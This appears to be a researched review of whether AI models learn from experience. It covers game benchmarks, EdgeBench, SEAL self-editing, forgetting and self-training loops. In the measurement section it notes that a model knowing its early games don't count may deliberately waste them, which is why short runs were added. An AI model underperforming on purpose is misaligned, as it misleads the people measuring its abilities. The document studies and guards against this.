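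That inference is weaker than it first looked, because the gain grew when Epoch later wrote a better guide. The new guide recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to take in the game. Following those steps takes less understanding than turning general advice into moves, so the larger gain shows that the models could carry out a good plan, but not whether they could have made one from their own experience.

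Epoch interpreted the July results as evidence that training distributions still limited models considerably, though it warned that a better set-up might improve their performance. In brief trials, neither code execution nor the coding tools Claude Code and Codex had made a significant difference. Epoch's conclusion was reasonable for the models it had tested, but models released over the next three months did learn from practice.

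### Measuring what practice adds

A model that knows its early games don't count may waste them on purpose, so comparing its first games with its last ones could exaggerate how much it learned. In late July, Epoch AI therefore added a second kind of run, in which the model gets only two games and knows from the start that both count. The learning score is the difference

$$L = T_{10} - T_{2}$$

where $T_{10}$ is the better of the last two games in a ten-game run and $T_2$ is the better of the two games in a short run. Suppose a model completes 9 objectives in the short run and 12 in the long one. Its eight practice games were then worth 3 objectives. Both numbers are the better of two games, so luck helps them equally. If Epoch had compared the best of ten games with the best of two, a model that learned nothing would still have appeared to improve.

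At the end of July, learning scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative. A negative score means a model did worse with practice than without it. If the negative scores were more than noise, they were a form of negative transfer from the model's own earlier games. Epoch blames poor note-taking. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3. Epoch also found that more capable models took better notes, as ARC Prize had found with Astra in ARC-AGI-3.

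The learning score doesn't isolate the effect of notes, since models can take notes in the short run too. It also leaves out anything a model learns between its first and second games. The score has a ceiling as well, so a model that completes 18 objectives in the short run can gain at most 3 from practice. A strong player can therefore have a lower learning score than a weak one without being a worse learner.

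To compare the models with people, Epoch AI also had 15 people play between mid-July and mid-August through a text interface much like the models'. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each, with a 25% bonus for being "better than AI" if they scored 10 and another 25% if they scored 15. Two people dropped out. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Epoch reported that frontier models on average did better than the median human and occasionally matched the best one. The test's makers had recruited the players from their personal and professional networks, and some already knew the game, so we can't infer much from the median about people in general.

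Comparing how much people and models learned is harder. A person can't forget the game and start again with only two attempts, so Epoch measures human learning as the better score from a player's last two games minus the better score from their first two. The players knew that the early games didn't count, which could have lowered their early scores and made them look like faster learners. But Epoch read the records of play and found nobody who had treated the early games as throwaways.

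### Astra's card

Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's update of 7 October 2026, as described in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch's profile page for a researcher who works on the test. The card lets a player bypass much of what makes the game hard, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it without working out its full potential. Because of Astra's results, Epoch has removed the card from the game and all the reference material, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it.

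Whether finding the trick counts as learning depends on how Astra found it. The strategy was legal, and the best human player in Epoch's study used it too. If Astra tried the card in an early game, noticed how much it helped and built its later games around it, then it learned from experience. But models can look up cards before they play, so one that is good at reading rules might have spotted the trick without practice. Short runs with the card allowed could settle this. If Astra exploited the card just as often when it had only two games, then practice contributed little to finding the trick.

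Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure learning more broadly than whether a model can figure out "one weird trick". This makes sense, because a single discovery that wins the whole game doesn't show whether a model can pick up the many smaller lessons that most jobs require. Epoch changed the rules after a model had won, which invites suspicion, but losing the card didn't significantly change the scores of several other strong models that Epoch checked. It also plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed as a side experiment. The human scores date from before the ban, so the top score that models are now compared against came from a player who had the card.

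### The auditors' objections

Epoch AI hired an outside organization, Generality Labs, to review the original version of EBR-bench. By Epoch AI's account, the auditors praised it as a game benchmark but thought it was weaker as a test of continual learning because the set-up kept models from showing all they could do, a problem called "under-eliciting". The models' notes contained contradictions and were often full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, timing compactions to fall at breaks in the game, and giving them many more games. They also wanted every model to use the same compaction method.

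Epoch accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn, but it rejected most of these suggestions. It regards organizing notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure. It also lets models use their developers' compaction methods, because customers would probably have them too. This is the right choice for a company that wants to know how a model will perform off the shelf. It is less helpful for judging whether a model could acquire a dangerous skill on the job, a possibility Epoch raised in July, because that depends on the most the model could learn. A low score on EBR-bench therefore offers little reassurance about that risk.

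The auditors were right that the set-up matters a lot. In August, Epoch compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near each model's context limit. At the lower setting, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, so no single setting suits every model. The compaction setting doesn't explain GPT-5.5's flat scores at the July launch, though, because those runs used the lower setting.

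Epoch tried runs of 18 games, found that they added little, and dropped them in September to save money. Runs of that length may be worth trying again with models that gain as much from ten games as Opus 5.5 did. Epoch has also added an optional set-up in which one model can direct up to four helpers that play at the same time. Epoch hopes the helpers will explore more varied strategies than a single model does.

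### Slay the Spire: a better-known game

Epoch AI's other card-game test, SpireClimb, uses Slay the Spire and its sequel. In both, a player fights a series of enemies, adds cards to a deck, and starts over after dying. Epoch reported on 14 October that frontier models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, they could barely beat Slay the Spire.

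This is fast progress, but newer models' higher win rates don't show that any model learned from its own games. Newer models may start with more useful knowledge. According to the blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), the original Slay the Spire was one of the most popular independent games of the last decade, so players have written plenty about it, but almost nobody has published advice on the version of Earthborne Rangers that Epoch uses.

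A smaller experiment with the sequel did test stored lessons directly. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, a system from Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions. For each decision, the software builds a new input from fixed instructions, the current game state, relevant rules, summaries of earlier runs, and tactical tips for recurring situations, rather than showing the model a running log of its game. At the lowest difficulty, the system won 3 of 10 games without the memory layers and 6 of 10 with the library of tips. The game's developers say that people win 16% of the time at that level, a figure that presumably includes many beginners.

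With only ten games per version, a gap of at least three wins in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The win rate was the same whether people wrote the tips or the software generated them from templates. Handwritten tips are a kind of strategy guide, so the improvement they bring isn't self-learning. More relevantly, the system reached difficulty levels 6 to 8 when it kept learning between runs, but only levels 2 to 4 when it didn't.

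### EdgeBench: improvement within one long task

Six days after Epoch published its flat scores, ByteDance's AI research group published results that seem to contradict them. *EdgeBench* (2026) covers 134 tasks, from software engineering and scientific data analysis to games, and gives models twelve hours or more on each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, two of the models that hadn't improved at Earthborne Rangers, kept raising their average scores throughout the twelve hours.

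In EdgeBench, the model builds something, such as a program or a mathematical proof, in a workspace where it can run its own tests. It can submit its work at any time to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases or criteria and returns feedback, and then continue from where it left off. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored the parts of the analysis separately, which showed the model that its description of how the source moved was limiting its overall score. The model focused on that description for about an hour, and the score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0.

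Progress on single tasks is uneven. The group's announcement, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), shows one task on which models improve steadily, one on which they stall after a fast start, and one on which they break through late. But the average over all 134 tasks is smooth and closely follows a formula called a log-sigmoid:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the best score so far after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the time to get halfway there, and $\beta$ controls how steep the rise is. Suppose the ceiling is 60, the halfway time is two hours and $\beta$ is 1. The score is then 30 after two hours, 40 after four and about 51 after twelve. Another twelve hours would add only about 4 points.

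The researchers derive the formula from a simple model of how work on a task advances. They treat each task as a network of small parts, in which finishing one part makes the parts connected to it easier. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that a model has already won. Progress is proportional to $x$, because finished parts help with the others, and to $1-x$, because only unfinished parts can still add to the score. The researchers also assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so they measure time on a logarithmic scale:

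$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

The solution is the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 1.

The average $R^2$ is 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but many S-shaped formulas would fit well because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging hundreds of such curves makes them smooth. In the researchers' comparison, the log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, and three other S-shaped curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. The data therefore barely favour the researchers' explanation over theories that would produce a slightly different curve. The formula is still useful for forecasting. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the scores up to the twelfth hour with a typical error of less than one point.

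A rising best score can also come from luck, since a model that keeps guessing will sometimes guess well. To check this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either continuously or as six separate two-hour attempts with everything erased in between. It averaged 43.0 when it worked continuously, while the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so repeated guessing doesn't explain all the improvement.

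However, some of the extra 6.9 points may not come from learning, because a model in a continuous run keeps its unfinished work as well as its lessons. A programmer who returns to a half-written program is ahead of one who starts over, even after forgetting everything about it. The researchers could separate the two effects by letting a model keep its notes but making it restart the work.

EBR-bench comes close to doing this, because every game starts from the beginning and only notes and summaries carry over. That probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two July results. GPT-5.5 could improve a piece of work while it still had access to that work, but it gained little from its notes when it had to start again. Feedback may also have played a part, since a model can learn much more about what to fix from a judge's scores for each part of an analysis than from losing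 a day in the game.

*EdgeBench* also compares how fast successive models improve. It uses 18 tasks on which models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points, and measures how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On the trend through the leading models, it doubled about every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions also improved their scores, so the faster gains didn't come only from submitting more often.

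Comparing models whose first attempts were equally good removes some of the advantage of prior knowledge, but not all of it. A newer model may have learned more in training about finding faults in programs, which helps only once it has a faulty program to work on. It could then improve faster than an older model that started equally well. Part of what the researchers call learning speed could therefore be transfer from training.

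The size of a model's context window also affects these scores. On 42 of the tasks, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although it could keep files in the workspace in both setups.

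## SEAL: a language model that writes its own training data

SEAL is a method in which a language model writes study material about something new and then trains on that material. In Earthborne Rangers, a model had to reread its notes to benefit from them, but with SEAL the lessons go into the weights. In tests at MIT, SEAL raised a small model's accuracy from 32.7% to 47.0% on questions about a passage it could no longer see (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). But the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on more.

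### Why deployed models keep fixed weights

A chatbot may save a user's correction as a note, but its weights don't change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives two reasons this is good for now. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, gives another reason in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Customers trust a model because it behaves the same way from day to day, but a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Developers also test a model before they release it, and their results apply to the weights they tested. After an update, they have to test the model again to know whether it still passes the same tasks.

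Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge through training on new material. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

A very small example shows how it happens. Suppose a program predicts bus fares by multiplying the number of stops by a single weight, $w$. It first learns from one-stop trips, which cost $2, so $w$ becomes 2. It then trains only on two-stop trips, which also cost $2. The program predicts $4 for these, and gradient descent lowers $w$ to reduce the squared error:

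$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1 \times 4(2w - 2)$$

Here 0.1 is the step size. The weight goes from 2 to 1.2, then 1.04, then 1.008. The program now gets two-stop trips almost exactly right, but its prediction for a one-stop trip has fallen from $2 to about $1.

Even a program with enough weights to fit both kinds of trip can forget the first when it trains only on the second. One weight isn't enough, so suppose we add another, $v$, for a fixed charge. The predicted fare is then $w$ times the number of stops plus $v$, and setting $w$ to 0 and $v$ to 2 gets every trip right. But if the program starts with $w = 2$ and $v = 0$ and again trains only on two-stop trips, it ends up at $w = 1.2$ and $v = -0.4$. It predicts $2 for two stops and $0.80 for one. The program forgets the one-stop fare because training on the new examples doesn't steer the weights towards the solution that also fits the old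 ones.

Training on both kinds of trip together would have found the flat fare. Mixing old examples into new training, called replay, is one of three common remedies that IBM lists. The others are limiting changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks and adding capacity for new skills. Many developers also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes little computation, but the extra weights still affect the model's answers to old questions, so LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

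### How SEAL works

Suppose SEAL is given a passage that says a town hall opened in 1890, ten years after the railway station by the same architect.

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", which in this experiment is a list of implications. It might write that the station opened in 1880 and that one architect designed both buildings.
2. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on these sentences, using LoRA.
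3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software does this for several self-edits, keeps the one that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more like it.

The fourth step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The action is writing a self-edit, and the reward depends on how well the copy does after training on it. In symbols, the aim is to make this average as large as possible:

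$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SE}\sim \mathrm{LM}_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(\mathrm{SE},\tau,\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the passage, $\tau$ is the set of questions about it, $\mathrm{SE}$ is a self-edit written by the model with weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward. Because the reward depends on $\theta$, a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so SEAL collects new self-edits in each round. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, but training was unstable, so they used a simpler method and trained the model to imitate the best edits.

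During this training, the software discards each copy after its test. The original model learns to write better self-edits, and it can then use this skill on passages it hasn't seen.

SEAL is only partly self-learning. People wrote the questions and reference answers that determine the reward, and another model, GPT-4.1, compared the model's answers with the reference answers. After this training, the model can learn from a new passage without human-written answers, but nothing checks whether its self-edit is accurate. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage. That would remove the need for human-written questions, but a model that misread the passage could write a wrong answer into its own test.

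### Absorbing a passage

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. The model could understand the passages when it saw them but couldn't reliably answer the questions without them. It went through two rounds of SEAL training, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage. The researchers then tested it on 200 other passages with 974 questions, first training a separate copy on each passage and then one copy on all 200.

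| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. The model had to train on the same information in several forms before it could use that information to answer questions, and SEAL training improved the forms it chose.

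SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions out of 974, practically a tie. With 200 passages, the lead is a more convincing 4.4 percentage points. But SEAL, unlike GPT-4.1, had received feedback on which text helped the particular model being trained.

A simple change to the prompt raised the score more than SEAL's training did. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% on single passages, compared with 47.0% for the SEAL-trained model in the table. SEAL training with the rewriting prompt then raised the score to 55.6%. Across the five prompts they tried, two rounds of training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. Much of what the model learned in the main experiment may have been to write longer and more detailed material, which a person could have got by asking for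 it.

### Test-time training and the ARC puzzles

SEAL's second experiment builds on test-time training, which updates a model's weights for the problem at hand and usually discards the updates afterward. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied this to Chollet's ARC puzzles. The software can hide the answer in one of a puzzle's example pairs, have the model predict it from the other pairs, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Rotating, mirroring and resizing the grids turns a few pairs into many training examples.

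The method needs solved examples of the new problem because gradient descent works by reducing an error, and computing that error requires a right answer. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no solved examples, so a player would have to gather its own evidence before it could train this way. A long document supplies its own answers, because a model can predict each word from the words before it and then compare the prediction with the actual word. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a method that trains a model this way to store a document in its weights. This helps the model remember the document but doesn't teach it to solve a problem whose solution isn't in the text.

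In SEAL's ARC experiment, the self-edit was a list of settings, such as which grid transformations to use, how fast to change the weights and how many times to go through the examples. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights and had no special training on ARC. It practised on 11 puzzles, and the researchers then tested five self-edits on each of eight new ones.

| Method | Success rate |
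|---|---|
| Examples in the input, no weight update | 0% |
| Settings chosen by the model before SEAL training | 20% |
| Settings chosen after SEAL training | 72.5% |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% |

The 72.5% means that 29 of 40 attempts succeeded. It isn't comparable with an ordinary ARC score because the researchers picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, which is also why the last row is 100%. People had also found a single configuration that worked for all eight puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to choose sensible training settings, but not that it can find better settings than its designers or solve puzzles that were previously out of reach.

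Test-time training alone improved ARC scores much more. Akyürek and colleagues solved 53.0% of the public puzzles with a model of eight billion weights, and 61.9% when they combined it with a system that writes programs. ARC Prize reported 47.5% for the researchers' method on the semi-private puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treated the grids as pictures and reached 60.4% on the first set of puzzles with a small model trained only on ARC.

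Their success also depended on transfer from earlier training on similar tasks, which The Decoder lists among the conditions that Akyürek and colleagues found crucial. A hobby project that mvakde describes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives an idea of how much this matters. A small model learned from the examples of all the puzzles together, without seeing the test answers. When it trained on each puzzle separately, its score dropped from 44% to 20%, so more than half of its success came from what the puzzles had in common.

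The same model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set. mvakde attributes the much higher scores of general-purpose language models mainly to training on large numbers of artificial puzzles. If so, their developers did the training in the months before the test instead of during it.

### Forgetting and the cost of an edit

Test-time training largely avoids forgetting because it discards each update. SEAL is meant to produce lasting updates, so Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a stream of eight passages. After each one, the model wrote a self-edit and trained on it, and the researchers tested it on all the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated but didn't collapse.

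SEAL's reward depended only on the current passage, so the training did not encourage the model to retain older knowledge. The researchers suggest a reward that also penalizes forgetting. This might work, but every test would have to include old questions, adding more computation to a method that already requires a lot.

Testing one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a model and then testing it with questions. In the passage experiment, each round tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, three times each to average out chance. These 750 small training runs took about six hours on two H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. Many other kinds of reinforcement learning need only a quick comparison with a known answer. Once SEAL's training is finished, absorbing a passage takes far less computation, but still much more than saving a note.

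### Attempts to reduce forgetting in 2026

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model remembers after a series of updates. They taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. They then asked questions that required the model to use each fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

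When the training repeated each fact in just two fixed formats, the main test model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%. How well the model remembered an earlier fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. In a separate test with ten later facts, the model kept 44% to 48% accuracy on the original fact if the later ones came with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference.

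This is encouraging for SEAL, since its self-edits also present information in several ways. The forgotten facts hadn't entirely disappeared. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning it. But 46% is low for twenty simple facts. The unmodified model answered 91% of questions correctly when the relevant fact was in its input, though under more lenient grading.

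Researchers have also tried self-distillation, in which a model acts as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has the new fact in its input, and training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) mentions claims that such methods allow nearly seamless continual learning. O'Neill and colleagues found a smaller benefit. When the student was trained on its own answers, it kept 27% to 31% accuracy on earlier facts, compared with 13% when it was trained on the teacher's. Both results were worse than ordinary training on varied examples.

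More updates cause more trouble. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four batches of 500 facts and kept only 31% of its recall of the first batch. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply after 50 edits and, for two fine-tuning methods, fell to nearly zero at 250. Even when a model retains a fact, it may not be able to use it. The editing method that retained facts best in *ForgetBench* (2026) did much worse when the questions used different wording.

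In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues let a model edit its own weights directly, without gradient descent (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights examined its wrong answers, wrote code to change some of its weights, and tested the changes on practice problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Much of the gain may come from finishing answers rather than from new mathematical knowledge, because the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the researchers asked for an edit that reduced such failures.

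The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could build on earlier improvements. The smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

### The dispute over continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. According to Transformer, he considers it a major bottleneck to general intelligence and doesn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Part of the argument is that employees are valuable largely for what they learn on the job.

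Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

Others doubt that changing the weights matters. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that larger systems will become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. Notes, databases and longer inputs already provide some of the benefits of continual learning, and Claude Opus 5.5's progress at Earthborne Rangers shows that a model can gain from experience this way.

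The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. If a solution means lasting weight updates that preserve old knowledge, the public research of 2026 supports Patel and Sutskever, since models still forgot a lot after a few dozen simple updates. Amodei may have been referring to unpublished work, which outsiders can't assess. If better use of notes also counts, Douglas's prediction looks much more accurate. Whether notes are enough probably depends on the job. A customer's preferences fit on a page, but it is harder to write down everything an experienced surgeon or mechanic has learned from practice.

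### Do deployed models learn from use?

The public sources reviewed here contain no evidence that any deployed frontier model updates its weights from ordinary use. Zweiger told MIT News, in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off". A year later, in November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described language models as trained once, frozen and then deployed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. A cutoff date doesn't rule out later updates to a model's behaviour, and companies don't disclose everything about how they run their models, so one of them could be updating a model's weights from ordinary use.

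Some companies offer to retrain smaller, specialised models on data collected while the models are in use. Datawizz (2026) advertises a service that can, for example, turn employees' corrections to a customer-support model's replies into training examples. The service tests each update against recent requests before releasing it in stages, so the model doesn't learn during the conversation.

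## Knights and Knaves: training a model on its own answers

SEAL needed people to write the questions and reference answers behind its reward. In a stricter form of self-training, a language model gets problems without answers, judges its own solutions, and trains on the ones it judged correct. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tried this with logic puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. One round raised the accuracy of a model with four billion weights from 31.0% to 40.7%, but a smaller model barely improved. Every model they tested gained more from training on the true answers.

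Many researchers use "self-improvement" more loosely. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts any loop that runs without people, even if a stronger model or a separate checker does the judging. An outside judge can supply knowledge that the model lacks, so results from such loops are weak evidence of what a model can teach itself.

### The puzzle and the loop

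On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Ann says "Ben is a knave", Ben says "Cleo is a knave", and Cleo says "Ann and Ben are both knaves". If Ann were a knight, Ben would be a knave, so his statement would be false and Cleo would be a knight. But then Cleo's claim that Ann is a knave would be false, and knights can't lie. So Ann must be a knave. Her statement is then false, which makes Ben a knight and Cleo a knave. This is consistent with Cleo's statement, which is false because Ben is a knight.

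Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. Only one answer is right, and software can identify it, so the researchers could hide the answers during training and still measure accuracy exactly.

In the simplest version of the loop, the model writes eight solutions to a puzzle. The same model, now with instructions to act as a critic, judges each solution 16 times. A solution counts as good if at least 10 of the 16 verdicts are "correct" and as bad if at least 10 are "incorrect". The software discards the rest, pairs good solutions with bad ones, and trains the model by a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

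$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the model's probabilities for the good and the bad solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its old behaviour. If training doubles the probability of the good solution and halves that of the bad one, the bracket rises from 0 to log 4 and the loss falls. The new model can then go through the loop again.

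### Gains by model size

Qi and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In a second version of the loop, the critic also explains what is wrong, and the model revises its solution.

| Model size (weights) | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
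| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The middle model gained about 31% in relative terms from training on its own verdicts. The smallest model's gain may not be real, because the column for own verdicts gives the result at the best of four thresholds for counting votes, and at the other three the smallest model did worse than before training. Picking the best threshold requires right answers, which a closed loop doesn't have.

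Qi and colleagues conclude that the loop needs a starting accuracy of roughly 30% on these puzzles. The evidence for that number is thin because they have no Gemma model that started between 7.8% and 31.0%. A Qwen result does fit the threshold. That model started at 17.3% and rose only to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% when it trained on true answers. A simpler explanation for the smallest Gemma model's result is that it could hardly do the puzzles. Tossing a coin for each person would score about 7.1%, almost as much as the model's 7.8%.

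Practice on easy puzzles transferred to hard ones. On puzzles with six to eight people, the middle model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after it trained on its own answers to puzzles with only two or three. Training with true answers raised it to 21.4%. The gap between the two methods grew when the researchers added a second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people. The model then scored 20.6% on the hardest puzzles if it judged its own answers in that stage, and 29.8% if the stage used true answers. Repeating the self-training on the same puzzles helped less each time. After three rounds, the model's overall accuracy was 44.1%, still lower than after one round with true answers.

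### The gap between generating and verifying

The puzzles are the only new input to a closed loop, so the loop can only work if the model recognizes right answers better than it produces them. This is plausible because checking is often easier than solving. Finding the answer to Ann's puzzle takes a chain of assumptions, but checking "knave, knight, knave" takes three comparisons. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

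Qi and colleagues measured how well the models could check solutions, using 50 right and 50 wrong ones. The middle model accepted 26 of the right solutions and 21 of the wrong ones. The smallest accepted 16 right and 15 wrong, so its verdicts contained almost no information. The middle model's verdicts weren't much better, but a weak signal can add up over thousands of pairs. After one round of training, the middle model accepted 31 right solutions and only 9 wrong ones.

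Revising has the same requirement. In a sample of 100 solutions by the middle model, revising each solution once corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. The smallest model spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, so revising didn't help it. The largest model was best at using criticism, and when trained on its own answers it scored within a point of what it scored when trained on true answers. If this trend continues, closed loops may work much better for today's frontier models, which are far more capable, but results from three small models aren't enough to infer that.

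The loop helped less with ordinary mathematics. Training on 20,000 general reasoning questions raised the middle model's score on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones. However, the same model judged answers to maths questions correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 53% to 60% for the knights puzzles, where it gained more. The training questions may instead have been too different from the test. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations.

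A program that learns Go by playing itself doesn't have the problem of judging its own results, because the rules of Go determine who won. But even when every result is judged correctly, we can't tell from that alone what a model gains from training on its own output.

### Amplifying and compounding

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) distinguishes two ways a self-training loop can improve a model. The loop amplifies if it makes the model more likely to give answers it could already have found with enough tries. It compounds if the gains grow from round to round, or if the model starts to solve problems it couldn't have solved before even with a great many tries.

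To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model has probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ in one try, its average over $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Training then raises its chance to 50% on four of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other six. Its pass@1 rises to 20%, but its pass@100 falls to 40%, because a hundred tries will almost certainly solve the four problems but none of the other six. The untrained model overtakes the trained one at 26 tries. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who asks each question once, but not for someone who can make a hundred tries and has a verifier.

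Strozzi found a crossover of this kind. A version of Qwen3 with four billion weights had to write short programs that transform text, given two examples of each transformation, such as turning "Maria Lopez" into "M. Lopez". Software ran each program on further examples and kept only those that got everything right, so the checking was free of errors. The model trained on its own correct programs for two rounds.

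| Test | Tries | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

In three further training runs, the starting model also outscored the trained model when each had 64 tries. Gains on the easier tasks slowed too, from an average of 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second across the four runs. By both tests, the loop amplified the model's existing ability but didn't compound its gains.

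The experiment ran for only two rounds, and the "starting model" had already trained on tasks of this type, so the comparison isn't with an untouched Qwen3. Strozzi also points out that the set-up may have caused the result. An exact verifier can approve only programs that the model has already managed to write, and nothing in the loop rewarded the model for trying unusual ones.

Qi and colleagues saw something similar in the middle Gemma model, whose pass@32 on the knights puzzles stayed at about 78% through three rounds while its pass@1 rose. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smaller puzzles have so few possible answers that tossing a coin for each person would score about 60% with 32 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) warns about this kind of accidental success. On MATH500, where guessing helps less, pass@32 also stayed flat, but at 94% it had little room to rise.

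### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

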